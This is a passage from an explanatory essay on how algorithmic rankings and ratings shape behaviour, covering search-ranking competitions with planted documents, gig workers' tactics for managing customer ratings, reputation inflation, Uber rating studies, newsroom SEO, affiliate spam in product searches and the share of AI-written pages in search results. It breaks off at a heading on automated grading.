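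Later competitions suggest that copying earlier winners isn't specific to one kind of search software. In *Competitive Retrieval*, Nachimovsky and Raiber (2024) had students compete to rank highly for several related queries at once. Some faced a ranker built on a neural network, and others one built on measured features such as word counts. The students again tended to copy earlier winners, though less so when they were allowed to use AI writing tools.

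Competing for several queries may also prevent authors from ever settling on one kind of page. In Nachimovsky and Raiber's model, each author divides a page's attention among m queries, and the ranker has an ideal share p for each query. With two authors and at least three queries, a pair of pages that neither author would gain by changing exists only if:

p ≤ 1 / (m − 1)

For three queries, the ideal share can be at most one half. Even at exactly one half, two authors who keep writing the best reply to each other's last page can cycle through the same pages forever. This part of the analysis assumes that they know the ideal share, so secrecy doesn't cause the cycling.

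### What students did when the winner was a plant

If people copy whatever comes first, anyone who controls the top position can influence what they write. Goren and Tennenholtz (2021) tested this in *Driving the Herd* with 100 students from a course on information retrieval, the study of how search engines find and rank documents. They ran 240 five-round competitions. The students started from a sample document about a query such as "barbados" and could write up to 150 words. After each round they saw all the competing documents and the new ranking, then revised their own. Those who ranked well earned a bonus towards their course grade.

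Only two real students took part in each competition. The other documents came from simulated players, which mostly reused what students had written in Raifer's competitions. In most of the competitions, the researchers also put their own document in first place and kept it there in every round, regardless of how the ranking software ranked it. The students didn't know about the planted document or the simulated players.

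| Condition | Competitions | What the researchers did | How students' documents changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 30 | Nothing | Relevance to the query varied but ended about where it began |
| One aspect, planted | 60 | Planted a document on one aspect of the topic, such as the Barbados flag | Moved towards that aspect |
| One aspect, biased ranker | 60 | Planted nothing, but used a ranker that favoured one aspect | Moved towards that aspect |
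| Off topic | 30 | Planted a document with the query words but without useful information, such as one about pirates linked to Barbados | Became much less relevant |
| Short | 30 | Planted relevant documents of about 30 words on average | Shrank sharply for four rounds, then grew slightly |
| No query words | 30 | Planted relevant documents that avoided the query words | Lost query words, then regained some |

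The most surprising result came from the last condition, in which the planted documents used abbreviations and other names instead of the query words, such as "Bimshire" for Barbados. Students removed the query words from their own documents, even though the actual ranking software rewarded documents that contained them and the students knew from their course that nearly all search methods do. In the control, off-topic and short-document competitions, students used more query words as the rounds went on.

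In the last round or two, the students put some of the words back. Goren and Tennenholtz think they did so because removing them hadn't helped and some of their documents had dropped in the ranking. Documents also got slightly longer at the end of the short-document competitions, which the researchers think may be because students noticed that shorter documents weren't rising and that the same document always came first. Goren and Tennenholtz had expected people to detect the interference eventually, which is one reason they kept the competitions short.

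The off-topic result may not fully apply to real websites, because the students' bonus depended only on rank and nobody was going to read their documents to learn about Barbados. Real site owners usually want readers to stay, return or buy something, so they would probably be less willing to abandon the topic. The experiment still shows how quickly people can give up relevance when they are rewarded only for rank.

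### How a false belief can become a norm

The students' mistake was reasonable, because they could see which document was first but not why, so they credited its most obvious peculiarity. A real search engine can mislead people in the same way without anyone planting a page. For example, a page with a very long introduction might come first on Google because hundreds of other sites link to it, which visitors can't see from the page itself. Competitors can copy the introduction much faster than they can get the links. If enough of them copy it, long introductions become an algorithmic norm, even if they don't improve a page's ranking.

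Economists call a similar process an information cascade. Suppose site owners decide one after another whether to write long or short pages, and only one of these suits the search engine. Each owner has a private hint that is right two times out of three and can see what earlier owners chose. If the first two choose long pages, the third does too, even with a hint for short pages, because the earlier choices suggest two hints for long ones. Every later owner faces the same evidence and does the same. The first two hints are both wrong one time in nine. If the first two owners disagree, the next two are back where the first two started, and in the long run the group settles on the wrong length one time in five. If a large group had pooled its hints honestly, it would almost always have found the right length.

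In the simple cascade, each person decides once and never learns the result. The students in the planted competitions got a new ranking after every round, which probably explains why some changed their approach. A false belief should therefore last longest when success is easy to see but test results are slow or hard to interpret. It can also last when testing seems too risky, as it did to the cable technicians.

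The competitions support only part of this account. They show that individuals will copy a visible winner even when this contradicts what they have learned about search engines, but they don't show a belief spreading through a community. Each competition had only two real students, who didn't know each other's identity and mainly reacted to a page the researchers showed them. No student heard a tip from a friend or read advice on a forum, which is presumably how the technicians' rumour spread.

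It is hard to judge from five rounds whether such mistakes would last longer on the open web. Site owners have more time and money to test their ideas than the students did, and some can compare results across hundreds of pages. They also have Google's published advice. But a student knew after one round whether a change had worked, while a site owner may wait months and then be unable to separate the effect of the change from the effects of new links, new competitors or an update to the ranking software. The planted document also stayed first whatever anyone else wrote. A real page can lose its place, and its imitators may then drop the useless features they copied from it, or copy useless features from the page that replaced it.

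## How customer ratings change gig work

Gig workers often don't know how a platform calculates their score, but they know that customers' ratings affect it. So they have a reason to choose customers carefully, keep them happy, and stop unhappy ones from leaving a rating.

Cameron and Rahman, in *Expanding the Locus of Resistance*, followed these efforts from the start of a job to its end at two companies they call RideHail (a ride-hailing service) and FindWork (a freelance marketplace). Cameron drove for RideHail and interviewed 63 drivers. Rahman interviewed 59 freelancers and 18 customers who used FindWork, and the company supplied private messages from 200 randomly chosen projects. Evidence like this can show what workers do and why they think it helps, but not how common each tactic is or how much it raises a score.

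### Choosing the customer

RideHail's software assigns rides, but drivers can avoid a bad rating by cancelling before pickup, because the passenger can't then rate them. Some drivers call first, supposedly to confirm the passenger's name, and cancel if the passenger sounds rude. One driver accepted a shared ride but cancelled immediately after getting a message that the passenger was in a rush. The driver reasoned that someone in a hurry would resent every stop at a yellow light.

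RideHail also penalises drivers who cancel too often, so some try to get the passenger to cancel instead. At airports, where drivers wait in long queues, a driver who dislikes the destination may invent a reason for the passenger to cancel, then keep their place at the front of the queue and wait for a better trip. Cameron encountered this as a passenger, when a driver who was apparently on the wrong side of the building insisted at least three times that Cameron had to cancel, which would have cost Cameron a fee.

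Freelancers on FindWork choose their own projects, and some ask customers to promise five stars before work starts. One bid very low in exchange for a guaranteed perfect rating. Both companies ban such requests, but workers had seen no sign that anyone enforced the ban. The next customer can't judge a freelancer's work from a rating that was agreed on before the work began.

One bad rating matters less when more ratings go into the average. RideHail averages a driver's last 500 rides, so one star instead of five lowers an established driver's average by 4/500, or 0.008 of a star. The same rating would lower the average of a freelancer with twenty equally weighted projects by 0.2. Refusing a rude passenger therefore does almost nothing for an experienced driver's average, but it may still be sensible because RideHail can block a driver at once after a serious complaint. One driver criticised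 a passenger who had kept others on a shared ride waiting, and lost access after the passenger reported an "inappropriate" conversation.

### Obeying rules that may not exist

Freelancers also adapt to the software directly, or to how they imagine it works. Bucher, Schou and Waldkirch (2020) studied this anticipatory compliance in *Pacifying the Algorithm*, a content analysis of 12,294 comments from an online community of freelancers. They found that freelancers undervalued their own work, tried to stay under the platform's radar, limited how much they approached clients, and kept their emotions in check.

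Bellesia treats limiting contact with clients as direct compliance with the algorithm and undervaluing work as indirect compliance. The difference seems to be whether the freelancer is responding to the algorithm itself or trying to please a client. Freelancers who contact fewer clients may be worried about what the software will detect, while those who charge too little are presumably hoping that a grateful client will leave a good rating, which the algorithm will then count in their favor.

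Undercharging can make ratings misleading even when clients are honest. A client who would give a $200 logo four stars might give the same logo five if it cost only $80. The lower price raises the rating without improving the logo, and the next client may pay $200 because of that rating.

Bucher and colleagues argue that freelancers help to create the algorithm's power over them, and do extra work in the process. If freelancers already obey a rule, the platform hardly needs to enforce it. But forums attract unusual cases, and forum comments can't show whether the platform had such a rule or whether obeying it improved anyone's score.

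### Keeping the customer happy

Many of the drivers' efforts are ordinary good service. They told Cameron that they kept the car spotless, offered water or gum, opened doors and thought about the music. Cameron and Rahman cite earlier research in which Instacart grocery-delivery workers went to other shops for out-of-stock items and paid for them themselves. In these cases ratings rose because customers got better service, although the workers bore the cost.

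Workers also hide irritation. The driver who wanted Cameron to cancel spoke in a flat, restrained voice that reminded Cameron of a parent trying to hide anger from a child.

A freelancer with a pleased customer can try to collect several ratings from the same project. One freelancer on FindWork was building a computer game for a customer who had praised the work so far and needed the rest of it. The freelancer suggested closing the contract, exchanging ratings and opening a new contract for the next stage. The customer didn't object, because giving another five-star rating took almost no time.

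Freelancers can raise their average rating by splitting a happy customer's project into several contracts. Suppose one happy customer gives five stars and one unhappy customer gives two, for an average of 3.5. If the freelancer splits the happy customer's project into four contracts and gets five stars on each, the average is (4 × 5 + 2)/5, or 4.4, for the same work. New customers also see what look like four separate successes. Splitting helps less where better-paid contracts count for more, as they do in Upwork's score, because each part of the project pays less.

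### When a job goes wrong

Messages on FindWork record a dispute between a customer and a freelancer hired to build an Android app. After more than 20 hours, the freelancer had not finished the app, and offered to refund two hours' pay and hand over the code once the customer had closed the contract. The customer threatened to leave a bad rating. The freelancer then refunded eight hours' pay, and the customer agreed to give five stars in return for the unfinished code. Anyone who looked up the freelancer afterwards would have seen a five-star rating for a project the freelancer had failed to complete.

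Other workers give up income to avoid being rated. A driver on a forum advised colleagues with an annoyed passenger to cancel the trip in the app near the end but finish the drive, so that neither side could rate the other. A driver who does this loses part of the fare, and the company's insurance doesn't cover the last stretch. One freelancer gave up the pay for 20 hours of work because a customer who hadn't paid couldn't leave a rating.

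Workers have few options for dealing with a low rating. RideHail drivers who expected one often gave the passenger a low rating too, believing the company would compare the two and discount both, though they had no first-hand knowledge that it did. Workers at both companies also filed disputes, usually without much hope. Having their own evidence could help. One driver used dashcam footage to refute a passenger's refund claim and got the money back.

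Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) find in *Algorithmic management and worker agency* that platforms later close the gaps that workers exploit with these tactics, so workers unwittingly help platforms control them.

### Why almost everyone has five stars

In one large online labour market, the average rating that employers gave workers rose from 3.74 stars at the start of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016, and the share of perfect ratings rose from 33% to 85%. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2019) also found that ratings had risen in four other online marketplaces, including one for short stays in people's homes.

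Ratings can rise without employers lowering their standards. Workers may have become more skilled, bad workers may have left, or the platform may have got better at matching people with jobs. To separate these improvements from reputation inflation, a rise in ratings without a matching rise in quality, Filippas and colleagues used employers' written reviews as another measure of how satisfied they were.

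They trained a model on early reviews to predict the number of stars from the text, then applied it to later ones. If a review from 2015 used the language of a four-star review from the early years, the model predicted four stars, whatever the employer had actually given. Over the whole period, the quarterly average of actual ratings rose from 3.96 to 4.86, while the average that the model predicted reached only 4.25. The share of the increase that the text didn't explain was:

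(4.86 − 4.25) / (4.86 − 3.96) ≈ 68%

With a larger set of training reviews from a later period, the estimate was 57%. Filippas and colleagues got a similar answer from a simpler check. They found 7,300 pairs of identical sentences in reviews from 2008 and 2015, and the later ones came with ratings 0.11 stars higher on average. Ratings as a whole rose by 0.21 stars between those years, so about half of the rise came without any change in wording. In a 2020 revision, Filippas and colleagues report that work employers called "terrible" got 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015.

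These estimates assume that words kept their meaning better than stars did. If employers also began using words like "great" more freely, ratings inflated more than estimated, and if employers became blunter in writing while their satisfaction stayed the same, ratings inflated less.

The platform also asked employers privately whether they would hire the worker again. About 15% answered "probably not" or "definitely not", though fewer than 4% of public ratings in the same period were three stars or lower. Among employers who answered "definitely not", 28% had publicly given more than four stars. When the platform later collected private scores on a numerical scale, those scores fell over several months while public ratings for the same jobs rose slightly, so better work is unlikely to explain the rise.

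Some of this generosity may come from the bargaining that Cameron and Rahman describe. In a survey by the platform that Filippas and colleagues studied, 20% of employers said they had felt pressure to leave a more positive public rating. Others said they didn't want to harm the worker. Private scores began to rise as soon as the platform published them in anonymous batches, so kindness, or at least reluctance to do harm, seems to matter even without pressure.

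### Why a low rating can cost more when ratings are high

A worker with nineteen five-star ratings and one one-star rating has an average of 4.8. At the start of 2007, this was more than a star above the average rating in the market. By May 2016 it was slightly below, so the single bad rating was enough to make the same record look worse than average.

Filippas and colleagues think this drives further inflation. As the average rises, the same low rating harms a worker more, so considerate employers become less willing to give it. Low ratings become rarer, the average rises again, and eventually even four stars can look like a complaint.

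Their formal model leaves out this last step, because it has only two possible ratings, good and bad. In fact, the penalty for a bad rating shrinks in the model as fewer employers rate honestly. Suppose half of workers succeed at 90% of jobs and the other half at 50%, and employers pay according to the success rate they expect. If everyone rates honestly, employers expect a worker with a good rating to succeed 76% of the time and one with a bad rating 57% of the time, a gap of 19 percentage points. If almost everyone gives good ratings regardless of the work, employers learn almost nothing from a good rating and expect about 70%, the average for all workers. A bad rating still means that the last job failed, so employers still expect 57% from a worker who has one, and the gap narrows to 13 points.

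The two accounts are compatible if more of the rating scale has come to count as bad. A worker may lose less for a rating that everyone recognises as bad, but four stars, once a good rating, now brings a penalty too. Filippas and colleagues present the idea that a given rating hurts workers more than it used to as a hypothesis, and they still refer to "likely causes" in the published version (2022). They have much stronger evidence that standards fell than for why they fell.

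### Whether ratings improve the service

Ratings can change how people work even when they are inflated. Uber is a good place to study this because drivers' phones record speed, braking and phone handling, so driving can be measured without relying on stars. Susan Athey, Juan Camilo Castillo and Bharat Chandar analysed about 6.9 million rides on UberX, Uber's main service, near downtown Chicago in early 2017, according to Stanford University's *How Uber steers its drivers toward better performance* (2025).

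At the time, Uber sent a first warning when a driver's average was below 4.6 over both the last 500 and the last 50 trips. A driver who got one star in every tenth rating and five stars in the rest would average exactly 4.6. Drivers who fell below 4.4 after a second warning had to pass a course to return, and Uber permanently removed those who then stayed below 4.4. These rules are in an earlier version of the study, Athey, Castillo and Chandar (2019), *Service Quality in the Gig Economy*.

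After a single warning, Uber drivers handled their phones less, kept a steadier speed, took more efficient routes and stopped closer to where passengers wanted. They continued to drive better after Uber told them that they were no longer at risk of removal. The drivers whom Uber removed had driven significantly worse than average by the phone measurements, so low average ratings did identify bad drivers.

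Uber didn't send the warnings at random, and some drivers may have received one during a bad spell that would have ended anyway. The improvement lasted, which makes this less likely to be the whole explanation. The warnings also combined a threat with information and links to advice, so it is hard to tell which part worked. Athey and colleagues think most of the effect came from the reminder, because few drivers were close to losing their access.

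The strongest causal evidence comes from an experiment at Uber, which already sent drivers a weekly summary of their driving. Uber gave a random group of drivers a more detailed dashboard covering individual trips. Their driving improved more than the control group's, and the worst tenth improved the most. The dashboard used data recorded by the phone, so the experiment is evidence that specific feedback improves driving, but it provides little evidence about whether passenger ratings would too.

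A single rating is in fact a poor guide to the driver. In the 2019 version of the study, differences between drivers accounted for only 4.6% of the variation in trip ratings, while differences between passengers accounted for about 30%. Most of the rest was unexplained. If each driver meets a random mix of passengers, the share of variation in an average of n ratings that comes from the drivers themselves is roughly:

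0.046 / (0.046 + 0.964/n)

Differences between drivers account for about half of the variation in average ratings when each average covers 20 ratings, and 96% when it covers 500. Drivers who complain that a single rating was arbitrary are probably right, but an average of 500 is mostly not arbitrary. However, a prejudice that many passengers share would not average out, and would look like a difference between drivers.

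### Comparing Uber with taxis

Athey and colleagues compared how UberX drivers and taxi drivers drove in Chicago. Only the taxi drivers have to take a two-week course and pass an exam. Passengers who order a taxi through Uber can rate the driver, but a low rating doesn't lead to a warning or put the driver at risk of removal. The 2019 version of the study found that UberX drivers drove better, by 0.16 standard deviations on a combined score. The final version, *Service Quality on Online Platforms*, revised in 2025, describes the two groups as comparable. UberX drivers did better on speeding, sudden braking and pickups, while taxi drivers used their phones less and took quicker routes.

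UberX drivers therefore provided similar service with much less screening, which Athey sees as a reason to reconsider licensing rules. The comparison can't isolate the effect of ratings, because the two groups also differ in other ways, such as how they earn their money and whether they own their cars. (Chandar was an Uber employee when the 2019 version was completed.)

Athey and colleagues built the combined score from the kinds of driving that earned higher ratings, so it also measures what passengers like. Passengers generally preferred smooth, steady trips, but some were in a hurry. During rush hour, UberX drivers' advantage over taxis in gentle braking and acceleration shrank, and they drove faster relative to taxis than at other times. The ratings don't reflect the preferences of pedestrians, who might want drivers to go slower.

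Detours are easier to judge, because a longer route rarely benefits the passenger. Liu, Brynjolfsson and Dowlatabadi (2021), in *Do Digital Platforms Reduce Moral Hazard?*, matched Uber and taxi trips with the same best route. Taxi drivers detoured by about 7% on airport routes, and by more when their passengers were not local. Liu and colleagues also followed drivers who switched from taxis to Uber, which helps rule out the possibility that Uber simply attracts more honest drivers.

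Ratings are only one of the things that change when a driver switches. Uber tracks the route and makes it easy to complain. In New York it adjusted the fare on one UberX trip in 170, while passengers complained about only one taxi trip in 6,356, according to VoxEU's *How digital platforms reduce moral hazard*. A driver who expects to lose the extra fare has little reason to take a detour, with or without ratings. Pay matters as well: Uber drivers were more likely to take detours on airport routes when surge pricing, the higher fares that Uber charges at busy times, was high. Liu and colleagues' results are good evidence that the whole system reduces detours, but they don't reveal how much of the reduction would remain if Uber dropped the stars. (Dowlatabadi also had a post at Uber.)

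### What ratings cost workers

Surveys and interviews suggest that many freelancers worry a lot about ratings. *New international research reveals majority of gig economy workers feel under threat* (2022), a University of Bristol summary, describes a study by Alex Wood and Vili Lehdonvirta of what they call reputational insecurity. The study used surveys of 436 workers in the UK and 430 elsewhere in Europe, and interviews in cities including London, New York and Manila. Among those surveyed, 67% in the UK and 62% elsewhere in Europe agreed that such insecurity was widespread. Some interviewees made free revisions to keep clients happy, and others cancelled the contract and gave the finished work away.

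These percentages measure how many workers agreed that a worry is widespread, which is not quite the same as how many have it. The surveys also didn't compare these workers with similar freelancers who find clients without a rating system, so they don't show how much worry the ratings add. A freelancer who relies on word of mouth can also lose work because of one angry client, though probably not every future client will see the complaint.

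Rice University's *Hidden costs of gig work* describes a study by Tianjun Sun, Yijue Liang and Ze Zhu in which workers who received negative ratings found it harder to stop thinking about work and performed worse the next day. The effect was stronger among those who felt less secure in their jobs. Workers also spent extra time answering complaints, appealing ratings or redoing tasks, which left less time to recover. The university's account supports the direction of the effect, but gives no sample size or effect sizes to show how large it is.

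The order of events is consistent with bad ratings harming workers, but doesn't prove that they do. A driver who is ill or exhausted on Monday may get a bad rating that evening and drive badly on Tuesday for the same reason. Only a comparison that separates the effect of the rating from the effect of the illness or exhaustion could show whether the rating did harm.

Sun suggests that platforms warn workers, or let them explain a poor review, before removing them automatically. Uber drivers in Chicago got warnings in 2017, and their driving improved. Athey and colleagues measured the drivers' braking, speed and routes but not their stress, so we don't know from that study whether the warnings also made them more stressed.

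## How search rankings change what gets written

Writers and site owners can improve a search ranking only by changing the page, the links that lead to it or the site that hosts it. They can't bargain with Google the way a freelancer can bargain with a client over a rating. Such changes are known as search engine optimization (SEO), and *Is Google Getting Worse?* (Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that at least 80% of web pages use it in some form.

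### What writers did about each signal

Writers usually respond to word matching by repeating the words people search for. For *Journalism’s transformation through digitalization in Turkey*, Ayçın (2022) interviewed the people in charge of SEO at four of Turkey's most visited news sites. One said that editors choose a keyword for each story and repeat it often so that the search engine notices it, and admitted that the result isn't good journalism. Another complained that writers had stopped using words nobody searches for, which made the language of news repetitive.

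Links are harder to produce, because they have to come from other sites. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a site's PageRank, a score based on links, as the share of time that someone following links at random would spend there. For *SEO inside Newsrooms*, Giomelakis, Karypidou and Veglis (2019) questioned managers at four Greek news organisations, and two of them said they traded links with other sites. A trade can help readers if it sends them to coverage that a small newsroom can't provide, but bought links are rarely useful to them. In *DeGenTWeb*, a study of websites whose text is mostly machine-written, He and Govindan (2026) found 32 near-identical sites that had no advertisements and all linked to customers of SAPE, a Russian network that sells links to sites that want to rank higher.

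Headings and titles help search engines work out what a page covers. The cats-and-blueberries article that Current Affairs describes had a section heading for a direct answer, which the article never gave. *It’s the worst quality results on Google I’ve seen* (Confino, 2024) reports that a search for "best bed sheets" returned dozens of articles with titles like "The 8 Best Sheets of 2024" and "The 22 Very Best Bed Sheets". These titles match what people type, and each product in the list can carry an affiliate link, which pays the site a commission when a reader buys. Food bloggers' long introductions also help with both search and advertising.

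In its guidance, Google also asks for experience, expertise, authority and trustworthiness. Sourcefabric's *SEO in the newsroom* advises publishers to show these with first-hand reporting and to have qualified people review articles. Both take time, and there are quicker ways to appear credible. He and Govindan found 18 sites with a shared advertising account, each of which credited all its articles to one invented author with an AI-generated portrait. Each site covered a single narrow keyword, such as eggs, and together they had published more than 290,000 posts. Other marketers rent space on a trusted site and fill it with affiliate links, so that their articles benefit from its reputation.

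In 2023 Google began ranking posts by ordinary users higher, so that someone with a broken muffler could find advice from people who had fixed one. According to Lily Ray, an SEO director whom Confino interviewed, spammers responded by putting their links on Reddit, LinkedIn and Google Docs.

Useful SEO makes a good page easier to find or use, but other SEO raises a page's ranking without helping the person who searched.

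| What search engines look for | Change that helps readers | Change meant only to lift rank |
|---|---|---|
| Words from the search | A headline that names the subject plainly | The same phrase in every paragraph |
| Links from other sites | A trade with a site that covers what this one can't | Links bought from a network of filler sites |
| Clear structure | Headings that lead to the answer | A heading that promises an answer the text never gives |
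| Signs of expertise | A check by a qualified person | An invented author with a generated portrait |
| Technical quality | Fast pages, and descriptions of images for blind readers | Image descriptions stuffed with keywords |

In *How Google perfected the web* (The Verge, 2024), Mia Sato credits Google's pressure on site owners with faster pages and more image descriptions, although the same pressure made websites look alike. A good headline helps a bad article as much as a good one, so how heavily a page is optimised for search is a poor guide to its quality. In a study of medical websites that Bevendorff and colleagues cite, people saw less expertise in more heavily optimised pages.

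### What changed in newsrooms

Search engines supplied 30–40% of the traffic at three of the four Greek news organisations and 10–20% at the fourth. Newsrooms have therefore changed how they write headlines. Large outlets such as the BBC and the Guardian often write two for the same story, a short one for the front page and a longer one with more keywords for the story page and the search results, though only two of the Greek newsrooms did this. Writing two headlines seems mostly helpful, since searchers learn very little from a pun that works next to a photograph.

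Search also affects which stories get written. All four Greek managers said SEO considerably influenced their outlet's choice of news, though they thought it influenced other outlets more. In Turkey, editors watched Google's data on popular searches and wrote about whatever was rising. They also produced "evergreen" pages on questions people always ask, such as which teas are good for a cold. Such pages may help readers, but Sözcü's chief digital officer said news sites repeated and updated their "who is" and "what is" pages so often that they had turned into "archived garbage".

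The managers disagreed about whether SEO harmed journalism. Sözcü's representative thought having fewer reporters and more SEO editors was against the public interest, while Hürriyet's SEO coordinator said the newsroom had simply gained a team. Of the four Greek managers, one said SEO did not lower the quality of journalism, one said it did a little, one quite a lot and one very much. All four still considered it essential because it helps people find the work. Sato made the same point on Marketplace's *Google Search may be the most powerful arbiter of internet content* (2024): "if Google cannot see our work, there's really no point in making it."

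These are the views of eight people, most of whom ran SEO for their employer. They know what their editors do, but neither study compared articles from before and after the newsroom adopted SEO. Newsrooms also don't know exactly what Google's rankings reward. A fellow of the Reynolds Journalism Institute talked to at least 15 people who work on SEO in newsrooms and concluded that no organisation had a secret formula. Some of the habits that editors learn may therefore be folk theories.

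### A year of searches for the "best" product

Complaints that search results had filled up with junk rested on anecdotes until Bevendorff and colleagues measured the problem. They took product categories from two public lists and searched for the best of each, from "best headphones" to "best anvils", for a total of 7,392 queries. They saved the top 20 results from Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, a privacy service that passes on Google's results, in August 2022 and then about every two weeks from late October 2022 to September 2023. They analysed 6.6 million results.

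For comparison, they ran the same searches on ChatNoir, a research search engine that covers 200 million popular pages. It ranks them with BM25, a standard formula based on how often the query's words appear on a page. Hardly anyone has a reason to optimise pages for ChatNoir, so its results give some idea of what a simple search engine returns when nobody is trying to manipulate its rankings.

| | Google (through Startpage) | Bing | DuckDuckGo | ChatNoir |
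|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results with affiliate links | 29% | 42% | 41% | 18% |
| Results that were reviews | 54% | 59% | 59% | 39% |
| Spam sites, as a share of the most frequent sites | 9% | 23% | 31% | 3% |

Only 2.35% of all pages in the collection that ChatNoir searches had affiliate links. The paper's abstract says that most search results use affiliate marketing, but on these figures that could be true only of the reviews among those results.

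Part of the gap between Google and ChatNoir is harmless. People who search for the best headphones want reviews, and Google returned more of them. If every page with affiliate links was a review, and ChatNoir had returned reviews as often as Google did, its share of pages with affiliate links would have been:

18% × (54 / 39) ≈ 25%

That is fairly close to Google's 29%. The same calculation for Bing gives 27%, far below its actual 42%, so a better grasp of what searchers wanted can't explain most of Bing's affiliate links.

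Bevendorff and colleagues then compared pages at different positions, leaving out those with more than 40 affiliate links. On average, pages nearer the top had more affiliate links and longer text. The correlation between position and the average was −0.99 for affiliate links and −0.98 for text length, negative because position 1 is the top. For most of the study, the average number of affiliate links fell by roughly 0.2 with each step down the results, or almost four between first and twentieth place. Higher-ranked pages also had more headings for their length and were easier to read.

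The higher-ranked pages were also more repetitive. One measure of this is the type-token ratio, the number of different words in a text divided by the total number. It was lower near the top, although the correlation was only 0.59 and the pattern broke down in the first five positions. This is weaker evidence of poor quality than it sounds, because the higher-ranked pages were longer, and a long text reuses more of its words than a short one by the same writer. Simple language also isn't a fault in a review.

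The researchers looked for keyword stuffing by checking how often words from a page's headings were repeated in its text. Contrary to their expectations, the overlap was smaller on higher-ranked pages. After reading some of the pages, they suspected that many had become lists of products with generic headings and a little filler under each.

Bevendorff and colleagues point out that you can't guess a page's position by counting its affiliate links, even though the correlations are so close to −1. They correlated averages over thousands of pages at each position, which cancelled out the large differences between individual pages. When they tried to predict position from a page's features, their predictions were always near the middle of the top 20. The links may not cause the high rankings either, since a site that earns commissions has more reason to pay for SEO and more money to do it with.

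### What Google's updates achieved

Google made eleven substantial changes to its ranking during the study. The two in August and September 2022 had the largest effect, and several spam sites disappeared from the results. The number of affiliate links on the most link-heavy 5% of pages dropped after September 2022, and again after updates in February and April 2023. Between updates, affiliate pages slowly regained their places.

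Spam sites rarely lasted long. They commonly started with reviews that looked genuine and later switched to masses of copied Amazon search results. Larger producers of low-quality reviews often vanished after a search engine update and then came back. Magazines seem to have been the most common type of site to enter the top 30 for the first time, which suggests that a low-quality review section on an otherwise respectable site had become a good business. Reviews therefore didn't necessarily improve when there were fewer spam sites.

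The evidence that Google's updates caused these changes is their timing, because there was no version of Google without the updates for comparison. Bing's results show that timing can leave the cause unclear. Bing's figure for the most link-heavy pages fell by almost 70% between February and August 2023, and the researchers couldn't tell whether Bing had acted against spam or had merely benefited when Google's updates put spammers out of business.

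In late August 2023 Google began to favour affiliate pages less. The difference in the number of affiliate links between first and twentieth place shrank from almost four to just over one, but the study ended a few weeks later, too soon to show whether this would last. Meanwhile the type-token ratio (the number of distinct words divided by the total number of words) fell on all the search engines in the study, so the text of the average result was getting more repetitive even as the worst affiliate spam declined.

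### The argument over the headlines

404 Media's *Google Search Really Has Gotten Worse, Researchers Find* brought the study to a wide audience in January 2024. Barry Schwartz, who runs the blog Search Engine Roundtable, found a sentence in the paper with nearly the opposite meaning: Google's results "seem to have improved to some extent" in the amount of affiliate spam. Google's public liaison for search quoted the same sentence, counted two spam sites among the most common ones at the start of the study and one at the end, and noted that the study covered no updates after September 2023. A Google spokesperson told Confino that product reviews don't reflect the quality of search as a whole.

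The critics were right about affiliate spam, and a drop from two sites to one is a small improvement. Some of the confusion comes from the paper. Its introduction says that search engines "seem to lose the cat-and-mouse game" with spammers, but its analysis over time finds that a constant back-and-forth is more likely. Search Engine Land's *New research study asks if Google Search is getting worse* compares this back-and-forth to Whac-A-Mole.

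The spokesperson also had a point about the choice of searches. A high position earns commissions most directly in "best product" queries, so they probably attract more spam than a search for something like a train timetable. But video reviews are affected too. Another study by Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024) found that at least a third of the YouTube product reviews that search engines returned were spam or low quality. Many people who say Google has got worse are remembering results from ten or fifteen years ago, and a study that began in August 2022 can't show whether they are right.

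### AI-written pages in search results

The study's data end less than a year after ChatGPT's release, so they mostly cover a time when spammers still needed people, templates or copied text to fill a page. Newer studies have measured how much of the text in search results comes from AI. That share doesn't measure quality, because both people and AI models can write helpful or useless pages.

The SEO company Graphite found in May 2024 that AI had generated 12% of the articles in Google Search. The figure was 14% in a later analysis reported in Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025), and the AI articles tended to rank lower. Law (2026), in *Google Doesn’t Punish AI Content; It Punishes Bad Content*, analysed the top ten results for 100,000 searches in June 2026 for Ahrefs, which sells SEO software. About 18% of the pages in the top three places had at least half AI text,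 and 5.3% were entirely AI-generated. The two companies used different detectors and samples, so some of the apparent rise may come from the change of method. (The article's title refers to 331,000 pages, but Search Engine Journal points out that the ranking figures rest on about 150,000.)

In Law's data, the share of pages with at least 80% AI text differed little by position, at 8.4% of first places and 11.7% of tenth places. Google had also indexed 40% of such pages, against 49% of pages with little AI text. Law argues that Google doesn't look for AI text as such, because a filter would produce a sharp drop rather than a gradual decline, and that AI pages do slightly worse because they are usually worse pages. That is plausible, but a mild penalty for AI text would produce the same pattern. Law also mentions that new sites with few links may use more AI, which would have the same effect.

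Bing seems even less selective. In 2025, the researchers He and Govindan ran 10,000 how-to searches on it, using titles from the instruction site wikiHow, to find sites that were mostly machine-written. To avoid mislabeling human-written sites, they judged a site only if they could test 15 of its pages. Their method wrongly flagged about one human-written site in 800. Of the sites they could judge, 13.6% were mostly machine-written, and 44% of searches had at least one such site in the top ten. The mostly machine-written sites had a median position of 12, compared with 11 for the others.

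These figures are minimums because the detector misses text from newer models. It flagged none of the test sites that He and Govindan built with GPT-6.1 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5.

About two thirds of the machine-written sites in Bing's results existed before ChatGPT. HackySackGame.com, for example, was an unused address in 2013 and later offered advice about injuries. In a broader sample that included sites from outside search results, 3.1% of machine-written sites included requests for subscriptions or donations, compared with 8.6% of other sites. Their owners appear to make money from single visits, and so to depend more on new visitors from search engines than on returning readers.

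Visokay and colleagues estimate that about 24% of pages across the web contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The Pew Research Center analysis *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) found clear signs of it on 10% of English-language pages in July, but on more than a third of those published since ChatGPT's release. Both groups sampled the same web archive and used the same detector, but Visokay and colleagues added a second detector for English pages and corrected for both detectors' errors, which may explain some of the gap between 24% and 10%.

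AI text is least common on the best-linked sites. Visokay and colleagues found it on 11.6% of pages in the group with the highest PageRank, which includes Harvard and the Internet Archive, and on 27.5% of pages in the lowest group, which includes many small businesses and personal sites. A search engine that favours well-linked sites will therefore tend to show a smaller share of AI text than the web as a whole, even if it doesn't try to detect it. That preference also gives owners of machine-written sites a good reason to buy links.

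## How automated grading changes student work

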